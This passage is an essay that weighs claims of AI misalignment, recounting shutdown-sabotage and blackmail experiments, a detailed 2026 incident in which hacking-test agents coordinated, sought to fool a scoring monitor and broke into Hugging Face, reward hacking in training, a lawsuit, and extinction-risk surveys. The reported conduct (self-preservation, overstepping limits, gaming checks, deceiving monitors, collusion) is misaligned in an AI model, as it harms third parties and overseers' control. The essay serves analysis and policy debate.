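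Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested shutdown more directly in the same year. Its researchers gave models a series of simple maths problems and then warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100.

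The fall from 79 to 7 supports Dignum, since it suggests that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions. When two researchers at Google DeepMind told the models that allowing a shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. The blackmail scenario was also contrived, because Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. But another of Anthropic's results counts against Dignum. In a variant where Claude first considered whether it was in a test, it used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those where it concluded that it was a test. If the artificial setting were producing the behaviour, one would expect more blackmail when Claude thought it was being tested.

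A constructed test can still be informative. Car makers learn how their cars crumple by driving them into walls built for the purpose, but those crashes don't show how often drivers hit walls. Similarly, the blackmail experiment provides very little evidence about how often an agent at work would blackmail anyone.

The most thorough criticism of this research comes from people who take the risk seriously. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The best-known chimpanzee, Nim, seemed to form sentences in sign language until his own trainer, Herbert Terrace, studied video recordings and concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers.

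Summerfield and colleagues find the same three faults in both fields. Researchers read human traits into another kind of agent, rely too much on anecdotes and description, and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for. A striking quotation from a model's reasoning, for example, can't show how common that reasoning is or whether it caused what the model did next. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to do this work more rigorously, whereas Dignum treats the artificial settings as a reason to discount the reports.

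### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, is a better test of the claim than any of these experiments because nobody designed it to find out whether agents would misbehave. The fullest outside account is by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment, and worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions.

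OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular weakness and bring back a secret piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Most of those later involved in the incident were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

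Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the 898 have not been solved by any model. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these found that it could leave messages in a store of software packages that all the agents shared, and it posted a request for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were writing there, and about 1,200 eventually did.

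The agents soon worked out how to calculate the secret data for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a second program would read their records and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool this second program, although OpenAI had not set one up.

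The agents' search led them to Hugging Face, which they thought might hold clues about the scoring. On 10 July one agent found working login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day agents got inside the company's servers. About 700 took part, including more than 90 percent of those that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began.

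An analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 showed an interest in the scoring program or its code. About 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach that program, and about 30 mainly wanted to find answers or other agents' work. Twenty-one also mentioned helping other agents. One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents whose computing budgets were nearly spent to run experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. One recruit that still had a large budget agreed, writing "Sacrifice rational".

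The agents often recorded that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server", and another acknowledged the problem but continued, writing "task impossible, peers doing it." One agent refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get access. But Wijk and colleagues found that at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

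Most of the leading agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

This account has weaknesses that Summerfield and colleagues would recognise. It includes counts as well as anecdotes, but AI agents read most of the records and labelled the motives, and the investigators had no time to check those labels carefully. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. About 7 percent of the records they evaluated contained entries that the agents had faked, though all the fakes they found were small trials. The basic facts are more certain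 than the motives, because the investigators could establish that messages were sent, data stolen and servers damaged without inferring what an agent intended.

### A failure of governance

Dignum calls deploying agents with broad permissions and no oversight "a governance failure, not an emergent property of the technology". OpenAI's own chronology provides a lot of support for that description.

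| Date in 2026 | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving each other notes in the software store | The store stayed in use |
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The store stayed in use |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the research network, and staff trace this to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test |
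| 4–5 July | The store crashes under the agents' traffic, and staff discover that somebody has taken administrator control of it | It took the store offline, closed the gaps it knew of and restarted hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | Agents take over part of OpenAI's own research systems and set off an alert | It stopped the test and linked its agents to the break-in |

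Staff who investigated the June alert had seen the message board, but when the tests restarted, the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about it or hadn't grasped its importance. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. One of the main findings, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), was that the company didn't know the attack was happening. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, whose office joined a coalition of states demanding answers, said OpenAI had "badly managed a security test".

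People made all of these mistakes, and stopping the test in June would have prevented the July attack. The mistakes explain how the agents got their opportunity and why nobody interrupted them for so long.

It is less convincing on access. OpenAI gave the agents computing power, large budgets, a shared store and a shared password, but not internet access. The agents reached the internet through a flaw in the store's software that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. Hugging Face didn't give them access to its servers either. People made this access possible only in the weak sense that they ran systems the agents could exploit. KQED described it more naturally when it said that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them "to leave the building".

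The governance reading also doesn't explain why the agents used their opportunity as they did. Companies run ordinary programs on badly configured networks every day without those programs forming teams, recruiting volunteers and breaking into another firm. The omission matters for the remedy because OpenAI closed the gaps it had found in early July, and its agents discovered others within days.

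### A case of misalignment

OpenAI looked for the cause of the conduct in the models' training. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly, and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In another, an agent had to publish a social media post with a particular time on it, but the site had no control for setting the time. The agent took over the computer it was running on to change the time, and it too received a reward.

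When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found that this kind of cheating had become more common as training went on, and so had probing the surrounding computer systems. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious, with agents sharing data they weren't supposed to. OpenAI believes this communication began with legitimate training in teamwork, which the models then applied where nobody wanted it.

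This is the gap between measure and intention that alignment researchers had long warned about. Two-thirds of the 100 agents in the analysis of motives also showed interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login details, which fits the same researchers' prediction that capable systems will seek resources. OpenAI prompted the agents to hack, but it limited each one to one target and one weakness, and the agents recorded that they were going outside those limits. The simple form of Dignum's claim, that tests prompt the behaviour, therefore fails here.

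The attack was not the only case. Besides the escapes that Anthropic disclosed, METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one people will get.

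However, explaining the incident as misalignment leaves out how much depended on the circumstances. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tampers with computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the sparse instructions it uses for research with the instructions and software it gives customers. In preliminary experiments, the customer setup could cut the rate of tampering more than a hundredfold. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that its products are safer than its research setup, but the result is plausible and is consistent with Dignum's view that the arrangement around a model matters as much as the model.

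How reassuring a hundredfold reduction is depends on the starting rate and the number of agents. Suppose one agent in 20 goes out of bounds under the research instructions. A hundredfold reduction would make that one in 2,000, and a company running a million agents would still have 500 going out of bounds.

The agents also did less to resist people than the word "attack" suggests. Nearly all their attempts to deceive targeted the scoring program or automated security checks, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive humans. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents noted the error and waited for the service to come back. No published evidence shows a plan to stay in control of anything after the test ended.

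However, correcting one agent didn't correct the group. On 19 July, agents built on a different unreleased model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the software store. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. No single agent had to defend itself for this to happen, because each left something useful for the next.

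Whether the agents "escaped" depends on what the word means. They got out of an enclosure that OpenAI had built to hold them, but no one has detected a desire for freedom in them. Dignum's statement is defensible as a claim about desire, but a hospital deciding whether to give an agent access to its records needs to know that the agents got out.

Both explanations can be true, because better management would have removed the opportunity and better training would have made the agents less likely to take it. OpenAI's agents had also learned their habits while the company was rewarding them for the conduct it later had to apologise for.

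### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 the Attorney General of California, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He argues that this makes OpenAI a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

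Bonta's view of responsibility is similar to Dignum's. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes him as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." Bonta blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, calls the attack a predictable result of that culture, and says the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

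But to argue that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, Bonta has to describe the models much as alignment researchers do. He alleges in his complaint that the company built models that disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. He cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that found models harder to supervise as they become more capable. This evidence would be irrelevant if agents did only what people had set them up to do. The case against the company depends on the models being misaligned and on the company having known it.

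OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, as quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This may help the company if the court asks whether it was more careless than its competitors. But it is an awkward answer to the charge that OpenAI should have foreseen the problem, because a lab should expect a hazard that every lab has encountered.

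The court has not yet ruled, and it will probably have to decide how specific the foresight must be. By the end of June, OpenAI had good reason to expect that some agents would go beyond the limits set for them. It is harder to argue that anyone there could have predicted that 700 of them would attack a particular company to find out about an imaginary examiner. But a firm that stores explosives carelessly can't defend itself by saying it didn't know which wall would fall. Judging by the published chronology, the responsibility gap that Andreas Matthias described looks small in this case.

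### Causes spread over thousands of interactions

Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, argues that liability rules require an actor, an action and a harm, and that they fail when the harm comes from thousands of interactions among agents. He describes what happened at OpenAI as organisation without consciousness. Without having to want anything, the agents communicated, used each other's discoveries, and produced a result that nobody could have predicted by inspecting one of them. He compares judging AI safety one model at a time to judging a financial system by examining a single bank.

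The July case supports his point about liability less than it first appears to. The investigators could trace nearly every message on the board to the agent that wrote it, and they named the agents that found the login details, opened the way into the servers and directed the others. More importantly, one company ran them all. California can sue OpenAI without deciding which of the 700 agents did what, just as a victim of a factory's pollution doesn't need to identify the worker who opened the valve.

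Suppose instead that the agents belonged to four different companies and met on a public website. One agent asks for help, another finds a password, a third works out how to use it, and a fourth does the damage. Each company could say that its own agent did something fairly minor, and that it couldn't have foreseen what the others would add. Fortunato's objection is strong here. A law could answer it by making all four companies liable for the whole harm, but only if someone can prove that their agents took part.

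Fortunato also thinks people are more likely to lose control gradually than in a single event. They give an agent a narrow task, it does well, and they give it more tools and less supervision. Each step can be reasonable, but together they can leave people with formal authority over systems they no longer effectively control. He sees companies as caught in a similar process, pursuing the rewards that investors and governments offer for more capable and more independent systems, much as agents pursue the rewards that companies set. He therefore wants to align agents with human intentions and companies with the public interest.

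Dignum would agree about the companies, but the agents need separate attention, because a well-run company can still unknowingly train a model to cheat. After the break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to allow deeper investigations of the most serious ones, ideally by independent researchers. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and which conditions in training and deployment produced them. In July's case, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the motives, but not the conditions that produced them or OpenAI's own safeguards.

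## Whether extinction risk and superintelligence can be assessed

The July break-in showed that agents can work against the people who run them, but that is far short of causing human extinction, and the break-in can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is. In her September essay on Thinking in Public, Virginia Dignum argues that nobody can make such an estimate properly without a model of how the event comes about, a reference class, and past data for calibration. She argues that extinction by AI has none of these, so she regards the figures of 10, 20 or 99 percent in the press as personal beliefs that nobody can check.

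### What an estimate needs

Suppose a town wants to know how likely its river is to flood next year. A model describes how rain in the hills raises the water at the town's dike, so engineers can work out what an unusually wet week would do. A reference class is a set of comparable cases to count. If the river flooded in 10 of the last 100 years, the town can start from 10 percent. Calibration means checking earlier forecasts against what happened. If forecasters have announced a 10 percent chance 200 times and a flood followed about 20 times, the town has some reason to trust their next 10 percent forecast.

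Nobody can check forecasts of extinction in this way. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that no established field has a track record of predicting such an event. Forecasters can't build one up by practice either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock holds forecasters to account by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, and then waiting. As Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, remarks, waiting is not a satisfactory tactic when the forecast is the death of all humans. (P(doom) is insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

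It is also hard to choose a reference class for AI. None of the thousands of technologies people have introduced has wiped them out, which suggests a tiny risk, though any survivors would see the same record however lucky they had been. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, instead compares AI to a more intelligent species. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, reports Hinton's advice to anyone wondering what it is like not to be the top intelligence: "go ask a chicken." The two comparisons suggest opposite conclusions about the risk, and no data can settle which is right.

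A good model can make up for missing cases. Dutch engineers designed the sea defences of the most populous part of Holland for a water level expected once in 10,000 years. Nobody has measurements going back that far, so they extrapolated from a much shorter record, which they could do because they had reason to think the sea would keep behaving in much the same way. The lack of a comparable model for AI is therefore the most serious of Dignum's three objections.

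Benthall looks for such a model in a standard formula: risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. For the town, these are the chance of a flood, the value of what it would reach, and the share of that value it would destroy. For extinction by AI, the exposure is at least everyone alive. But "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard, and the vulnerability depends on how AI would cause extinction. If AI helped somebody build a lethal virus, for instance, epidemiologists would know more than AI researchers about how many people it could kill. Benthall concludes that people who fear this should worry about public health and disarmament rather than AI. His breakdown also partly answers Dignum, since specialists can study several parts of the risk now, even if nobody can combine them into a single number.

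### The public estimates of September 2026

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collected the best-known estimates of the chance of doom the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.99 percent, Elon Musk at about 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25 percent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton said 10 to 20 percent, but told CNN that anybody who gives such a figure "is really just making a wild guess", a view Dignum shares.

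Dignum takes the wide spread of estimates as a sign that no evidence supports them. Some of the spread arises because people are answering different questions. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was for the death of all humans within a decade. Amodei's was for a "catastrophic outcome", and other estimates include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. But Yampolskiy and LeCun would disagree under any definition. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. That could explain some low estimates, although people who already worry about extinction are also more likely to read about it.

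### What AI researchers say in surveys

The most quoted evidence about the field as a whole comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 of them, or 17 percent, responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the survey in 2023, which offered $50 to researchers who had published in six conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses, or 15 percent. Each respondent received one version of the extinction question, chosen at random.

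| What probability do you put on... | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same? | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 answers) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 answers) |
| future AI advances causing the same within the next 100 years? | No such question | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 answers) |

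The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

These answers are inconsistent. Extinction through a failure of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction by AI in general. Yet its median estimate was twice as high in both years. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this might be noise, or that people find a more specific scenario easier to believe. The second explanation looks more plausible now that the gap has reappeared in a much larger sample.

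Other questions were just as sensitive to wording. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace and colleagues warn against treating the forecasts as a reliable guide to the truth.

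Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions, because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" point of view. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answers this criticism well in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 95 percent of those who started reached the end, and respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5 percent. Still, the result can certainly depend on who answers. When the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk put a similar question to their audience, the median was around 50 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

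O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues think it was a mistake to ask for a probability (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). In 2024 they asked AI researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and analysed 4,260 responses to their survey. Only 3 percent named existential risk, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 9 percent for misinformation. They present this as a corrective to the attention extinction receives. But a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The two surveys are compatible, and together they suggest that many AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, though it is the main worry of only a few.

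### The Swedish dispute over "half of AI researchers"

In 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wrote in *Time* that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent risk of AI wiping out humanity. *AI*, in the University of Gothenburg's *GU Journal*, reports that critics called the survey behind this claim too small and unscientific. A fact-check, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, disputed the claim because only four percent had responded to the question.

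That objection seems to rest on a misunderstanding. The 162 researchers who answered the question about losing control are just under four percent of the 4,271 whom AI Impacts contacted, but AI Impacts put that question only to a random subset of its respondents. A random group of 162 gives a rough but usable result, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. AI Impacts also asked the wider group of respondents about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example, and 48 percent gave those at least a 10 percent chance.

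Tegmark's wording was a bigger problem. He wrote about AI researchers in general, although five out of six of those contacted hadn't answered. He also mentioned only extinction, although the question included severe disempowerment, and AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. The fact-check adds that respondents to another question were twice as likely to expect a good outcome as a bad one. This is true but doesn't contradict Tegmark, because someone can expect a flight to go well and still refuse to board if the chance of a crash is 10 percent.

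### Deciding without a reliable figure

Grace accepts that the forecasts aren't very reliable, but argues that nobody can avoid guessing, since a government that decides not to regulate AI is betting that the risk is low. She would rather it consider the rough guesses of thousands of informed people than rely on an unstated guess. She adds that the surveys disprove the reassuring belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

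The lack of a reference class doesn't show that the risk is small, either, because it undermines an estimate of "one in a million" as much as an estimate of "one in ten". Dignum also writes that there is "no empirical evidence of existential risk from AI". If she means that nobody has observed AI causing an extinction, this would remain true until it happened. If she means that nobody has observed any of the steps that might lead there, the July break-in is evidence of at least one such step.

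The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without having a figure for the probability of extinction. In Gowers (2026), *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, he explains that he joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He relays the reasoning of the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, which is 0.1 percent of everyone alive.

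The calculation assumes that the risk is at least 0.1 percent, because a measure can't remove more risk than exists. It is safer to ask what share of the risk a measure would remove. Suppose a $10 billion research programme would remove one hundredth of the risk, however large the risk is.

| Risk of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2 million | $1,200 |
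| 1% | 820,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.1% | 82,000 | $120,000 |
| 0.001% | 820 | $12 million |
| 0.00001% | 8 | $1.2 billion |

US government departments commonly value preventing a death at more than $10 million. By that standard, the programme is worth its cost if the risk is above roughly 0.001 percent. Officials could approve it without knowing whether Hubinger's figure is ten or even a thousand times too high.

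The same reasoning fails for measures with serious downsides. Suppose that a long pause in AI development would also remove one hundredth of the risk, but would cause a million deaths by delaying new medicines. If the risk is 10 percent, the pause saves 8.2 million lives in expectation and is clearly worthwhile. If the risk is 1 percent, it saves 820,000 and does more harm than good. The decision depends on whether the risk is 1 or 10 percent, and nobody can calibrate an estimate well enough to tell. Dignum's objection therefore matters most for the most drastic proposals.

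Critics have good reason to think this kind of arithmetic is open to abuse. The share of the risk that a measure removes is also a guess, usually made by the measure's supporters. The stakes can also become so large that they outweigh every other consideration. Benthall notes that the exposure could include every human life until the sun burns out. If that comes to 100 trillion people, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them counts as saving 100,000 lives, and nobody can prove that a given proposal lacks such a chance. A campaigner could use the calculation to demand a ban on AI, and a company could use it to demand the right to build AI first, on the grounds that it is slightly more careful than its rivals.

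Harford tells a story about Louis XI of France to illustrate the power of a forecast that nobody dares to test. The king had decided to execute his astrologer and asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer said that he would die three days before the king, and he survived.

One protection against this is to count only people now alive and to check whether a decision changes across the range of plausible estimates. Another is to forecast events that people can check. Tetlock is involved in a project where AI forecasters predict AI disasters of various sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. According to Harford, they put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. Nobody can yet say whether these figures are accurate, but the forecasts of smaller disasters will build a track record.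 People can also watch for the abilities a dangerous system would need. Scribner's list includes long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

### The argument that superintelligence is a misconception

Dignum doubts that AI will ever have the range of abilities that the extinction argument assumes. Tarnoff quotes *The AI Paradox*, where she compares expecting AI to match or surpass human intelligence to expecting aeroplanes to lay eggs because they keep getting better at flying. One of her two main reasons is that human intelligence developed through cooperation, communication and group living, so "true superintelligence lies in human cooperation" and not in a single machine. The other is that language models don't think or know anything, but "merely simulate patterns extracted from their training data".

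The comparison with aeroplanes can also be used against her argument. Aeroplanes don't lay eggs, but they fly faster than any bird, and only their flying matters to people who fear an air raid. The Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2025) similarly argues in *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of fate") that AI could take power without surpassing people at everything. It would only have to be sufficiently better at enough of the skills that matter for taking power. He doubts that tying a shoelace is one of them, but thinks language may be, because people exercise so much of their power by speaking and writing.

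Dignum's point about cooperation plausibly explains how human intelligence developed, but it doesn't show that machines can't cooperate. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries and divided up work within days of finding a message board. If groups are more intelligent than their members, that is a reason to expect more from a million cooperating agents than from one. Language models have also learned from a vast written record of human cooperation.

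Häggström replies to the point about patterns by applying the same reasoning to Albert Einstein. Every atom in Einstein's brain was completely stupid, so by that logic Einstein couldn't have been intelligent. The reply shows that a system built from simple operations may still be intelligent, but not that language models are, which was still disputed in Sweden in 2023. Moa Johansson, an AI researcher in Gothenburg who co-wrote a newspaper article accusing Häggström of scaremongering, told GU Journal that ChatGPT was nowhere near general intelligence and that making a neural network bigger wouldn't necessarily produce superintelligence.

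### What AI could do by late 2026

Since then, researchers have collected much more evidence about what AI can do. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Häggström told his audience in May 2025 that this length had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour, doubling every seven months. At that pace it would have reached about six hours by November 2026. Instead, METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR now uses harder tasks and most of them involve software.

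The change in mathematics is more dramatic. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that within 22 years AI could prove theorems worthy of the top journals. They expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-unsolved problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A month later, the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved with AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

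These results support Dignum's view that experts forecast badly, but in this case the experts had underestimated AI. Their figures for extinction are not necessarily too low as well, because how soon AI becomes capable is a separate question from whether it then kills people.

AI has done worse at inventing ways to improve itself. Unlike a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, a new training method has to be developed through expensive experiments, and the inventor must judge which ones are worth running. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without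 fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. These results matter because the fastest imagined route to superintelligence is the repeated self-improvement that I. J. Good described in the 1960s.

AI's record undermines any version of Dignum's claim that limits what AI can do. According to Tarnoff, her book lists creativity, complex reasoning and reasoning about how concepts relate among the things AI struggles with. That no longer safely describes systems that settle problems mathematicians had worked on for generations. Perhaps these systems still only find patterns, but if so, finding patterns is enough for a great deal of original work, and describing AI this way no longer shows what it will be unable to do.

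The record doesn't affect Dignum's claims about understanding. A proof is valid whether or not its author understands it, so no number of proofs can show that a machine comprehends or feels anything. They also can't show that a machine has moral standing, meaning interests that count for their own sake, or that it can bear responsibility. Her argument for holding people responsible doesn't depend on machines performing poorly.

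Better AI performance may still make that responsibility harder to exercise. Häggström describes a study in which doctors who used an AI system diagnosed patients less accurately than the system did alone. If that became normal, he expects hospitals would still require a doctor to make the important decisions. The doctor would then be formally responsible for the system's decision, even though overruling it would be unwise and the doctor might not understand the grounds for it.

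## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

A newspaper that puts human extinction on its front page has less room that day for families who lost their benefits, whatever the true risk of extinction. In February 2026, Virginia Dignum wrote in *Fear, Futures, Responsibility* that "existential hype diverts attention from real harms", including bias, job losses and environmental costs. In September she wrote on Thinking in Public that headlines about AI exterminating humanity shift attention from the people responsible "towards something that no one can hold to account". The February complaint is about which harms people notice, and surveys and budgets can provide some evidence of that. They provide very little evidence about whom people blame, which is the subject of the September complaint.

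Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that present harms lose resources as well as attention. Their position paper for the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accepts that AI has long-term risks but objects to treating speculative disasters as calculable, because this "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today toward imagined catastrophes tomorrow".

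The worry is older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, from 2022, quotes a humanities scholar who noticed that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence very easy to talk about, which doesn't mean it is the greatest risk. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Two days after Dignum's September essay, Lennard (2026) complained in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons.

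### The argument in steps

Critics usually state the distraction argument in a sentence or two. Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and five colleagues, most of them philosophers, wrote it out in full in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. (Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.) Their version is as follows.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they ask to regulate themselves. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks. And it leads politicians to aim their proposals at future systems.
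2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anybody. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction, because it excited investors before the worry about extinction followed. They attribute executives' prominence to their wealth and power, and point out that such people in the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down.

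They also find little sign that companies talk mainly about the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called its Gemini model's biased and historically inaccurate pictures "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Politicians addressed present harms too. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks.

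They conclude that the claims behind the argument are "largely unsupported", though they allow for some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice and abuse from the training data, while someone worried about extinction may think that this does nothing for the risk they care about.

The verdict seems fair for the argument as they reconstruct it, but the critics don't need that much. All four effects work through investors, executives or politicians, and Dignum's February complaint would survive if none of them were real. A leaner version would be:

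1. People and institutions have limited time, money and attention for the dangers of AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes up some that would otherwise have gone to present harms.
3. Present harms deserve it more.

Attention and resources are limited. Whether talk of extinction diverts them from present harms is a factual question, and the answer may differ for the public, the press, funders and parliaments. For example, a voter can worry about both problems at once, but a ministry can't easily have the same official work full time on each.

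### Public concern

The best evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced the samples for gender and political views.

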